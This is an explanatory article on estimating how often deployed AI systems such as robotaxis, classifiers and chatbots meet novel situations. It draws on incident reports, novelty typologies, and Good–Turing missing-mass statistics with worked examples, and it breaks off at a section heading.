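# Measuring how often deployed AI systems meet novel situations

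## What counts as a novel situation

The novelty rate of an AI system is the share of cases it meets in use that are of a kind absent from some earlier body of experience, such as its training data or its developer's pre-release tests. Developers can test a system on only a limited number of cases. After release, a driverless car has to handle whatever road conditions arise that day, and a hospital model has to handle whichever patients come in. A good test result is evidence about the kinds of case in the test, so how well it predicts later performance depends partly on how often other kinds occur. Researchers estimate that frequency with statistics on rarely seen kinds, with programs that flag unfamiliar inputs, and from the operating records of car fleets, online platforms, hospitals and chatbots.

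All of these methods first need a definition of "novel", which is harder to give than it looks. On 12 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, met a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes clear weather, a dry road and daylight. The bus had its red lights strobing and both stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person advising it from Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

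Whether that situation was novel depends partly on the reference set, meaning the past cases it is compared with. One possible reference set is Waymo's training data, which outsiders can't inspect but which very likely includes school buses. Another is the fleet's own history, and the situation was almost certainly not new to the fleet. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, and NHTSA judged that similar incidents had likely happened before. A third is a list of known hazards, and the situation was certainly not new by that standard, because Waymo had filed a recall over the same behavior a month before the incident.

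The unit of exposure matters as well. If the fleet makes this mistake once a week, its rate is one event in two million miles. If the cars also meet a thousand stopped school buses that week (an invented figure), the rate is one event in a thousand buses, which sounds much worse, though both rates are correct. The natural unit is a message for a chatbot, a patient for a hospital, and an upload for a content platform.

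Someone also has to decide when two situations are the same. "A stopped school bus" is an old situation, but "a stopped school bus on a four-lane road, with other cars driving past it and a remote assistant giving the wrong answer" may well be a new one. A kind is a group of situations that the person counting treats as the same, and the more finely they divide situations into kinds, the more novelty they will find. Without such a rule, every situation would count as new. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) concedes that everything in the real world is philosophically novel. It gives the example of an AI agent whose world model sets the maximum range of missiles at 50 km and which then meets one that flies 51 km. The researchers expect small variations like that and would rather not study them as novelties.

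Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turn this into a formula. A new case w′ is novel if

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all past cases w in E.

Here E is every case the system has met so far, whether or not it has retained any of them, D measures how dissimilar two cases are for the task at hand, and δ is a threshold. A new case is novel if even the most similar past case differs from it by more than δ allows. Teams must choose D and δ, so two competent teams with the same logs can report different novelty rates without either making a mistake.

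### The types of novelty

The simplest type is a new object or class. In the talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, gives the examples of the Onewheel (a one-wheeled electric board) for automated cars and COVID-19 for systems that read chest X-rays. He also describes a classifier that identifies insects to help judge the health of streams. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and the classifier reached about 90% accuracy on them. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone dealt with everything outside the 54 taxa.

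A situation can also be a new combination of familiar parts. Drawing on about 30 years of work on self-driving car safety, Phil Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). Any decent training set contains all three. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the pedestrian is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow".

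A changed mix contains familiar cases in new proportions. A car in Austin, for example, meets few school buses in July but meets them every weekday morning in September. Boult and colleagues allow this to count as novelty.

Sometimes the input stays the same but the correct answer changes. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, illustrate this with a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing one of each type of piece, so the right move in a familiar position is different. Similarly, a car with a flat tire responds differently to the same turn of the steering wheel.

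An adversary may build a case to make the system fail, as with the "cyclic" attacks on strong Go-playing programs that Holder and colleagues mention. Past rates are a poor guide to how often such cases will occur, because an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it. Natural conditions don't respond to the system in this way. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that snow will not change the way it falls to confuse a classifier.

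Finally, a situation can be ordinary but rare, and the sample happened to miss it. Koopman illustrates this with the Powerball lottery, where the odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338. In a sample of a million tickets, the probability that none won it is (1 − 1/292,201,338)^1,000,000, or about 99.7%. The equivalent on the road is dry pavement made slippery by spilled oil or sand.

This last type is easy to confuse with distribution shift, which is a difference between the mix of cases a system was built on and the mix it meets in use. (Shift that develops over time is usually called drift.) If x is the input and y is the correct answer, the mix is a joint probability, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). More school buses in September change P(x), new chess rules change P(y | x), and a new disease puts probability where there was none before. The jackpot involves no shift, because the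 lottery and its odds are the same and the sample was simply too small. A shift monitor can therefore correctly find nothing while new kinds of case keep arriving, and Koopman argues that on public roads there are enough such kinds to matter in total.

A shift can also occur with a novelty rate of zero, when only the mix of familiar kinds of cases changes. If the correct response to a familiar input changes, a count that sorts cases by input alone will miss the change. To catch it, the definition of a kind has to include the correct response.

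### Novel is not the same as rare, hard or mishandled

A situation is novel if it is missing from the reference set, regardless of how rare it is in the world. A jackpot is still rare after one has entered the reference set, but it is no longer novel. Common things can also be novel. Koopman mentions heavy parkas for a system trained in summer, and high-visibility vests for one trained away from construction zones.

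Difficulty is also distinct from novelty. Looking back on a four-year US research program on novelty, Holder and colleagues report no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because it depends so heavily on the system attempting the task. Failure is distinct from novelty too, as these four cases show.

| | Handled | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | A pole-balancing program keeps the pole up under changed gravity | The insect classifier gives a species outside its 54 taxa one of the 54 names |
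| **Familiar** | The insect classifier correctly names a specimen from the 54 taxa | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus a month after a recall over the same behavior |

The pole-balancing case comes from Boult and colleagues. In CartPole, a standard simulation, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole from falling. They put a near-optimal program into worlds where gravity or the length of the pole differed from what it assumed. The program never corrected its assumptions, but within reasonable limits it did just as well. It did worse when a steady sideways force acted on the cart, and its performance fell further as the force increased. Boult and colleagues therefore treat regret, the extra loss compared with the best available action, as a separate quantity, and they call novelty with almost no regret "managed".

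AI systems also commonly fail on familiar cases. Lohn noted in 2020 that the best image classifiers had accuracies in the high 80s percent on the standard ImageNet test, whose pictures come from the same source as the training data. A system can also recognize a situation and still respond wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes a defect in which cars on faster roads might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane.

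### Koopman's definition of an edge case

People who work on self-driving cars mostly call novel situations "edge cases". Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it may be on the street. He rejects the way companies often use the term, which is to suggest that an embarrassing incident was too unusual to worry about. In his slides for a talk, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026), he puts the definition more briefly, "If the AI is not trained on it, it's an edge case". He argues that any mistake by an autonomous vehicle therefore shows "by definition" that the vehicle met an edge case, unless its equipment was defective.

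This way of thinking helps engineers. They can't excuse a failure by saying the situation was rare, and it leads them to recheck the training data after every failure, including near misses. It also covers the parkas and the vests, which a search for strange events would miss.

Using a car's failures to identify cases that were under-represented in its training data is circular as a measurement. Every failure counts as an under-represented case, so failures on familiar cases are ruled out by definition. A count of failures also misses cases that were rare in the training data but that the car handled anyway, so it cannot show how often edge cases occur.

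The school bus incidents show the problem. Waymo finished updating the software on all affected cars in November 2025. A year later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update. One can still say that the cars were under-trained on school buses. Koopman allows that retraining may not work, and suspects that bad habits are hard to remove from systems that learn the whole driving task end to end. But there are other possible explanations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes the original defect as cars stopping for a bus and then moving off too early, and mentions features designed to keep them from impeding priority vehicles. This suggests, but does not establish, that the behavior came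 from a design decision. In the January incident, a person gave the wrong answer. Every one of these is an edge case under Koopman's definition, and no observation could count against it.

Koopman anticipates objections and attributes them to doubts about whether anyone can improve the training. A separate problem is that the claim "failures come from under-training" is circular if the failures themselves are the evidence of under-training. Researchers can make the claim testable by counting the training examples of each kind before looking at the outcomes, then checking whether failures cluster where examples are few.

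### Formal typologies

Researchers on "open-world" AI, which is built for settings whose designers cannot list everything in advance, have mostly defined novelty without reference to failure. The largest effort was SAIL-ON, the program that Holder and colleagues look back on, which the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. *NovPhy* (2023), a test environment built on that work, gives the program's working definition of novelties as situations that violate the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world. Ten teams built agents and six evaluated them. The two groups were kept separate so that the novelties would come as a surprise.

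SAIL-ON sorted novelties into eight types according to what had changed: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environment, goals and events. In chess, an extra column on the board is a new object, and rooks and bishops swapping their starting squares is a new relation. The list is useful for designing tests that vary more than the objects. It doesn't show how often each type occurs, and its boundaries were loose enough in practice that different groups applied different standards.

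Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, tried to tighten those boundaries. They define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any particular agent has seen, so an evaluator can test two agents with different histories on the same novelty. They do not count a new example of an existing type of object as novel. *AI Autonomy* (2022) instead defines novelty relative to the agent, and separates things the agent has never seen from things that are merely surprising in their context.

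A Powerball jackpot is not novel if novelty means a change in the environment, because the lottery has not changed. It can be novel if novelty means distance from past experience, as in the general definition of Boult and colleagues. The second definition is the useful one for estimating how often a deployed system meets something its tests did not cover, because the first leaves out every rare case that the sample missed.

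Dietterich's simpler scheme has no types and nests four spaces: what the task needs, what the system can represent, what the designer knows about, and what is possible. A classifier that learns only enough to tell its 54 taxa apart can represent little beyond the task. Dietterich suggests that large language models can represent nearly everything people know. If so, wholly new objects should be less of a problem for a chatbot than new combinations.

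### From novelty to expected harm

A novelty rate alone does not show how dangerous a system is. For that, the expected harm per case splits in two:

H = r × f₁ × s₁ + (1 − r) × f₀ × s₀

Here r is the novelty rate. The conditional failure rate f₁ is how often the system fails when the case is novel, and s₁ is the average severity of those failures. f₀ and s₀ are the same quantities for familiar cases. Koopman's definition in effect sets f₀ to zero, and a log of failures then gives only the product r × f₁, not each factor separately.

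The insect classifier gets about 10% of familiar specimens wrong. It can answer only with one of its 54 names, so it misidentifies every insect that belongs to none of them. If all errors are equally bad, errors on novel insects cause more total harm than errors on familiar ones once r exceeds 0.1 × (1 − r), which happens when more than one specimen in eleven is novel. Below that rate, improving accuracy on familiar insects is the better use of effort.

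Safety engineers already reason in a similar way. The car-industry standard ISO 26262, as Lohn describes it, rates a hazard by its severity, the likelihood of exposure to it, and how controllable the situation is. Lohn argues that whoever certifies an AI system will have to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how well the system handles them when it can't safely stop and ask for help.

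Lohn would also replace the two classes with several, from "in-distribution" to "very far" from it, because performance tends to decline gradually. Deep Speech 2, an older speech recognizer, got 3 to 4% of words wrong on sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, 23% on Indian-accented English and 43% on speech with simulated noise. Human listeners got 5 to 8%, 22% and 31% wrong on the same three kinds of speech. The harm formula then becomes the sum of frequency × failure rate × severity over all the classes, which is more accurate but requires estimating all three quantities for each class.

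## Estimating the chance that the next case is of a kind never seen

The harm formula needs a value for r, the novelty rate. A log of past cases cannot show it directly, because the kinds that matter are the ones missing from the log, but it does contain indirect evidence. Suppose a team has logged 10,000 cases and sorted them into 360 kinds, of which 120 occur once, 40 occur twice, 20 occur three times and the rest occur more often. (The figures are invented.) If the next case comes from the same source, the probability that it belongs to none of the 360 kinds is about

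f1/n = 120/10,000 = 1.2%.

Here n is the number of cases and f1 is the number of singletons, or kinds that occur exactly once. (This f1 is a count, not the failure rate f₁ in the harm formula.) The ratio f1/n is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of all kinds not yet in the sample. When the log is the reference set, the missing mass is the novelty rate.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War while attacking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the software testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*. *The Voice of Optimization* (Bertsimas and Stellato, 2020) explains that part of the key was a three-letter sequence from a book that listed all the possible sequences in random order. There were too many to test, so Turing wanted to check some of them and estimate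 the chance that a new one would turn up. Good published the method in 1953.

### Why singletons carry the information

Of the 10,000 cases in the log, 120 are singletons, meaning that no other case in the log is of the same kind. These are the only cases that would have been new had they arrived last. If the cases are independent draws from one unchanging source, each was equally likely to come last, so the share of singletons, 1.2%, is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a case is new after 9,999 others. The team wants the chance after 10,000, which is slightly smaller. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) cites a limit of 2/(n + 1) on the difference, which here is 0.02 percentage points.

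The algebra for a single kind gives the same result. A kind with probability p adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass, because it counts only if none of the n cases is of that kind. Its chance of being a singleton is np(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1). The two expressions differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is noticeable only for common kinds, and those are almost never missing or singletons.

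Rare kinds that happen to appear in the log are overrepresented in it. The 120 singletons make up 1.2% of the log. Good and Turing's general formula estimates the total probability of the kinds seen k times as (k + 1) × f(k+1)/n, which for the singletons is 2 × 40/10,000, or 0.8%. A typical singleton therefore has a probability of about 1 in 15,000, although its share of the log is 1 in 10,000. Corrections like this one leave some probability for the kinds that haven't been seen.

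Lee and Böhme prove that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on the expected values of such counts, and hardly at all on how many kinds exist. It equals f1/n, minus f2 divided by the number of possible pairs of cases, plus f3 divided by the number of possible triples, and so on, plus a remainder. The remainder shrinks exponentially as the log grows. In the example, the second term is less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

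More sophisticated formulas improve little on Good–Turing. Using every term in the series removes nearly all the bias but makes the estimate too noisy to be practical. Lee and Böhme instead used a genetic algorithm to search for better combinations of terms. It found estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, which reduces the typical error by only about a tenth. Esty (1986), in *The Efficiency of Good's Nonparametric Coverage Estimator*, found that even when all kinds are equally likely, Good's formula is more than 85% as efficient as the best estimator for that case.

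*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method to cases that are compared by distance instead of sorted into kinds, which suits Boult and colleagues' definition of novelty. To get the estimate, the team counts the logged cases that have no other logged case within the threshold δ and divides by n.

### How precise the estimate is

How far 1.2% might be from the truth depends heavily on which guarantee one asks for. Esty (1983), in *A Normal Limit Law for a Nonparametric Estimator of the Coverage*, proved that in large samples the error follows a normal distribution under very general conditions. The page for scikit-bio's *skbio.diversity.alpha.esty ci*, a function in a Python library for biologists, gives the variance as

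W = [f1(n − f1) + 2n × f2]/n³,

and the 95% interval is f1/n ± 1.96√W. For the example this is 1.2% ± 0.28 points, or roughly 0.9% to 1.5%.

Another result needs no large-sample approximation. Bertsimas and Stellato take it from work by McAllester and Schapire in 2000, and use it to decide when they have sampled enough problems to have seen nearly every type of solution. With probability at least 1 − β, the missing mass is below

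f1/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/β)/n).

For β = 0.05 the second term is 9.2 points, so the missing mass could be as high as 10.4%. This margin is more than 30 times the other, although both calculations use the same log and 95% confidence level, and both require independent cases.

Most of this gap arises because the width of Esty's interval depends on the log's f1 and f2, while the 9.2 points are the same for every log of 10,000 cases. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) derives the largest mean squared error the estimator can have under any distribution, which is about 0.608/n. For 10,000 cases that is a typical error of 0.8 points, compared with 0.14 points when calculated from the example's counts. The worst distribution has about 11,700 equally likely kinds. A log from such a source would contain about 4,300 singletons, whereas this one has 120.

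The rest of the gap is largely due to the proof giving a looser bound than necessary. Applying Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors, to Skorski's worst case gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. People who have looked at the log and believe the cases are independent don't need to plan for 10%.

Esty's interval is unreliable when singletons are scarce. If f1 and f2 are both zero, it becomes 0% ± 0, which no finite log can justify, so the cautious bound of 9.2% is safer to report. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable in relative terms for every distribution, so distinguishing a missing mass of one in a million from one in ten million requires some assumption about the rare kinds. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that Good–Turing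 converges as fast as any estimator can under one common assumption, that the probabilities of the rare kinds follow a power law.

The estimates above are for the total probability of all unseen kinds. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) limits how common any single unseen kind could be. For one kind that the team names in advance, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3/n, here 0.03%. For the most common of all the unseen kinds, whatever it is, Painsky's formula gives about 0.1%. This second limit holds because at most a thousand kinds can have a probability of 0.1% each. Each has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of being absent from 10,000 cases, so the chance that any of the thousand is absent is just under 5%. If the missing mass is 1.2%, it must therefore consist of at least a dozen kinds, and no single new test will remove most of it.

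### How many new kinds to expect

Testers may also want to know how many kinds are missing, since each may need a test of its own. The statistician Anne Chao's lower bound, which Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, apply to software, is

f1²/(2 × f2) = 120²/80 = 180.

To derive the bound, let λ be the expected number of times a given kind appears in a log of this size. The chances that it appears zero times, once and twice are about e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Summing each over all kinds gives the expected values of f0 (the number of unseen kinds), f1 and f2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f1² is at most 2 × f0 × f2 for these expected values, so f0 is at least f1²/(2f2).

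The two sides are equal only if all the kinds have the same λ. If their probabilities differ, there are more than 180 unseen kinds, and we can't tell from the log how many more. A million extra kinds with a combined probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear in 10,000 cases. They would also make no practical difference to the missing mass, which is why the missing mass is easier to estimate than the number of unseen kinds.

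Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates the question of how many kinds exist from the question of how many will turn up in a given further period. The second has a famous answer. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had 118 species with a single specimen, 74 with two, 44 with three, and so on. Fisher found an answer, and Good and a colleague, Toulmin, improved on it in 1956. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, work through their version:

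118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

The alternating signs come from the series expansion of 1 − e^−λ. The chance that a kind is absent in the first period and appears in the second is e^−λ(1 − e^−λ). Replacing 1 − e^−λ with λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − … turns this into the chance of appearing once in the first period, minus the chance of appearing twice, plus the chance of appearing three times, and so on. Summing over all kinds gives f1 − f2 + f3 − ….

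For the 10,000 cases, the first three terms are 120 − 40 + 20 = 100. If the later counts keep shrinking, the full sum lies between 80 and 100 new kinds. A missing mass of 1.2% implies about 120 cases of currently unseen kinds in the next 10,000. The two estimates are compatible because some of those kinds will turn up more than once.

When the future period is t times as long as the past one, the series becomes

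f1 × t − f2 × t² + f3 × t³ − ….

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) points out that this estimator reduces to Good–Turing when predicting only one future case. For another 5,000 cases (t = 0.5), the estimate is about 52 new kinds. Eriksson has derived the first principled prediction interval for this estimator, which is about ±18 in this example.

### How far ahead the forecast reaches

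The series fails soon after t passes 1 because the powers of t grow very quickly. For a future three times as long as the log (t = 3), the running total is 360 after one term, 0 after two and 540 after three. A single kind that occurs ten times in the log subtracts 59,049 from the total.

Orlitsky and colleagues control this by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, which cancels much of the error. They prove that such estimates can work for a future sample up to about log n times as large as the past one, and that no method can go further for every distribution.

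For 10,000 cases, log n is 9.2, but this doesn't justify forecasting nine periods ahead, because the theorem fixes the horizon only up to a constant factor. The theorem also measures error as a fraction of the largest possible number of new kinds, which is one per future case. Over 20,000 further cases, a 1% error is 200 kinds, more than the 180 unseen kinds that Chao's formula estimates in total.

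*Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that the data needed to improve a forecast grows quickly with t, the number of future cases divided by the number already logged. When t is at most 1, halving the worst-case error takes a log four times as large. At t = 5, it takes a log about 64 times as large, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Typical data are easier to forecast from than the worst case. Eriksson drew samples of about 1,000 words at random from *Hamlet* and forecast the number of new words in a sample five times as large. Nominal 95% intervals around the estimator of Orlitsky and colleagues contained the true number only 15% of the time. Intervals around Eriksson's estimator contained it about 95% of the time, though this fell to 78% for a source with 5,000 equally likely kinds. A team can reliably forecast one further period of the same length. It can also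 forecast five, but should first test the method on its own older data.

### Light and heavy tails

Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the rare kinds. A discovery curve plots the number of distinct kinds found against the number of cases examined, and its expected slope at any point is the missing mass. The curve flattens if rare kinds together account for little probability (a light tail), but keeps rising if there are so many of them that they make up a substantial share of cases (a heavy tail).

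The example log is consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. One light-tailed possibility is that exactly 180 kinds are missing, each with a probability of 1 in 15,000. A heavy-tailed possibility is that the number of kinds found grows as n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Eriksson estimates α by dividing the number of singletons by S, the number of kinds found so far, which here gives 120/360, or one third. The forecast of new kinds is then S × ((1 + t)^α − 1).

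| Total cases logged | Light tail: new kinds since 10,000 | Light tail: missing mass | Heavy tail: new kinds since 10,000 | Heavy tail: missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.2% | 0 | 1.2% |
| 20,000 | 88 | 0.62% | 94 | 0.76% |
| 100,000 | 180 | 0.003% | 416 | 0.26% |
| 1,000,000 | 180 | practically 0 | 1,311 | 0.056% |

At 20,000 cases the two forecasts are hard to tell apart, and both agree with the Good–Toulmin range of 80 to 100. At 100,000 cases the missing mass differs by a factor of almost 90. This difference matters a great deal for a testing budget, because collecting ten times as much data nearly eliminates novelty under the light tail but reduces it by a factor of less than five under the heavy tail. Under the heavy tail, about one case in 1,800 is still of a new kind even after a million cases.

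A team can check its existing log for signs of a heavy tail. The ratio of singletons to kinds settles at a constant under a power law and falls toward zero under a light tail. Corbet noticed that his ratio seemed not to change over time. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) gives a more elaborate way to estimate α, but Eriksson shows that the simple ratio converges at least as fast and finds that it does better in practice. Neither method can establish that the power law continues among kinds much rarer than any in the log. The heavy-tail columns are therefore a projection, and a team should recompute them as data come in.

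### When cases are not independent

Good–Turing assumes that cases are independent, but real cases often arrive in bursts. A blackout like the one in San Francisco in December 2025 puts many driverless cars in front of dead traffic lights on the same evening. If the burst adds 50 cases of one new kind to the log, that kind looks common even though it reflects a single event. It adds nothing to f1, the number of kinds seen exactly once, so the estimate comes out too low.

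A burst that brings many new kinds at once has the opposite effect. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program whose 100th test run enters a rarely visited part of the code. Each piece of code counts as a kind, and one run can touch many pieces. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f1/n rises from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which is 3 in 100, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth of Good–Turing's.

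The same remedy would suit a car fleet or a chatbot, with the day or the conversation as the unit. If a blackout produces 50 cases of one kind on a single day, that day then counts toward the estimate. Eriksson likewise argues that, for butterflies, days are more plausibly independent than specimens. The sample shrinks, however, because 10,000 cases from 50 days leave only 50 units, and the estimate becomes the chance that the next day includes a new kind of case.

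Sometimes no unit is large enough to make a forecast possible. In Eriksson's extreme example, all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. A fleet that has never been through an earthquake is in a similar position.

### When the source changes

The 1.2% estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same mix of cases as the log. Suppose that 5% of next month's cases come from a new city, and that all of them are of unfamiliar kinds. The novelty rate is then 0.95 × 1.2% + 5%, or about 6.1%. The old log contains no sign of this increase, and Esty's interval doesn't account for it, because the interval covers only random sampling error.

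Teams can check for drift by holding back the most recent cases. With 10,000 cases, for example, a team could compute the estimate from the first 8,000 and then count how many of the last 2,000 belong to kinds absent from those 8,000. If the estimate is 1.4%, the count should be about 28. If it is 80, the estimate was too low for them, and repeating the test with 2,000 cases chosen at random helps to show why. A random split mixes old and new cases, so if the estimate fits the random split but not the split by date, the likely explanation is drift or bursts. Using only recent data reduces the problem, but it also shrinks n and widens the interval.

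### When the sorting is wrong

Sorting errors distort this estimate more than they distort most statistics because it depends on the rarest labels. If a reviewer mistypes a label, or a labeling model creates a new category for a familiar case, the result is often a false singleton, a kind with only one member. If 50 of the 120 singletons arose this way, only 0.5% of the log would be mislabeled, but correcting the errors would lower the estimated missing mass from 1.2% to 0.7% and Chao's bound, which squares f1, from 180 to 61.

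More data will not fix this. If 0.5% of all labels are mistakes that each appear only once, f1/n never falls below 0.5%, and the discovery curve keeps rising as if the tail were heavy.

Errors can also make the estimate too low. A reviewer may put a new situation into the nearest existing category, which removes a singleton. Duplicates also remove singletons, because a case that occurred once is counted twice. Eriksson mentions a survey of tropical fish in which several divers may have reported the same fish, producing "illusory" repeat sightings. Similarly, a chatbot log may contain the same message twice because the user's app resent it after losing its connection. If 30 of the 120 singletons were duplicated this way, the estimate would fall to 0.9%.

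False singletons, cases wrongly labeled as the only one of their kind, are easy to find. A team can reread 120 cases in an afternoon, and should do so before publishing any estimate. Wrongly merged cases are scattered through the common kinds, so finding them requires checking a random sample of the whole log. Even when every label is right, f1 also depends on how finely the team divides cases into kinds.

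### When the sampling steers itself

Some of the best evidence on Good–Turing in engineering comes from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds many generated inputs to the software under test. When a fuzzer has run for a week without finding a bug, its operator wants to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input will expose one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as the butterfly problem, with each input as a specimen and its path through the code as its species. If no input so far has exposed a bug, the first one that does will belong to a new species, so the missing mass is an upper limit on the residual risk.

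Applied to an AI system, the 1.2% is an upper limit only on the risk from novel kinds, which is r × f₁ in the harm formula, because the failure rate f₁ cannot exceed 1. Failures on familiar kinds add to the total risk.

Böhme tested the approach on six open-source programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer, AFL, violates an assumption of the method. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and alters it to produce more inputs. This moves the search toward unexplored code, so the probability of reaching a given rare path changes during the campaign. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

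*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimators substantially understate the true risk for fuzzers that steer in this way. The estimators average over the past, when the chance of finding a particular bug was lower. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough may have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Such underestimates are more dangerous than the overestimates Lee and Böhme found in 2025, because they lead people to release software too early rather than waste testing time.

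Liyanage and colleagues found a partial fix. They cut a campaign into short stretches, within which the steering changes little, and shuffle the order of the inputs in each stretch. They then estimate the discovery rate for each stretch and fit a straight line to these estimates on logarithmic axes. In week-long campaigns on five programs, this method reduced the forecast error at least tenfold for four of them compared with a standard method from ecology. Its forecasts remained useful up to three times the length of the campaign.

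Ecologists steer their sampling too, for instance by searching more thoroughly around a spot where they have found something rare. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how they correct for this with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by one divided by its probability of entering the sample. This works only if they know those probabilities.

AI developers often don't sample cases at random. Red-teamers, who try to provoke failures in a model before release, follow up on whatever worked last time, and safety staff mostly read conversations that a filter has flagged. If a team computes f1/n from such a log, the result at best estimates the chance that the next red-team attempt or flagged conversation is of a new kind. To estimate the rate for ordinary users, the team needs a random sample of ordinary use, even if most of it is dull.

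## How finely situations are sorted, and why the answer depends on it

The grain, or how finely a team sorts cases into kinds, can move the novelty rate almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the team puts every case in the same log of 10,000 into one kind called "normal use", there are no singletons and the estimated novelty rate is 0%. If the team makes the exact millisecond of each case part of its kind, nearly every case is a singleton and the estimate is close to 100%, although Good–Turing works correctly with both sortings.

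Between these extremes, splitting kinds into narrower ones can raise the novelty rate but never lower it, because a case that fits no broad kind in the log can't fit a narrower one either. The rate climbs quickly when kinds are combinations of factors, such as weather, road type and lighting. Ten factors with five values each make 5^10, or about 9.8 million, kinds. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance that the next case is new after 10,000 others is about 99.9%.

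| Factors | Possible kinds | Novelty rate after 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 4% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 53% |
| 7 | 78,125 | 88% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 99.9% |

Real factors are less evenly distributed than this. Suppose each of the ten factors takes its usual value 90% of the time and each of its other four values 2.5% of the time. There are still 9.8 million possible kinds of situation, but the novelty rate after 10,000 cases is only about 8%, because most cases have at most two unusual values. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* correctly says that there are too many combinations to test a driverless car on all of them, but this doesn't show that the car will often meet one it hasn't seen.

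### Blind-spot mass

A kind that appears once in a log is hardly better covered than one that is missing, so it can make sense to count both. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all kinds seen fewer than τ times:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), taken over all kinds x with N(x) < τ.

Here P(x) is the probability of kind x, and N(x) is the number of times it appears in the log. At τ = 1 this is the missing mass. A higher τ sets a stricter standard for how many examples a kind needs before it counts as supported. The system's overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

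accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported kinds + B × accuracy on blind kinds.

Pal and colleagues tested the idea on data from body-worn motion sensors, which a program uses to recognize the wearer's activity. They took the recordings of two people from PAMAP2, a public benchmark, and cut them into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorted by activity alone, the windows fall into 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six steps, makes 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement, in three steps, makes 78. Blind-spot mass rose as the sorting became finer.

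Their headline figure comes from a second dataset of 1,674 windows and 12 activities. When they sorted the windows much more finely, by tilt and intensity, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds seen fewer than five times. They then sorted 275 hospital admissions by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code and got 95% again. They conclude that this kind of blindness is a general property of deployed machine learning.

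### Checking the 95%

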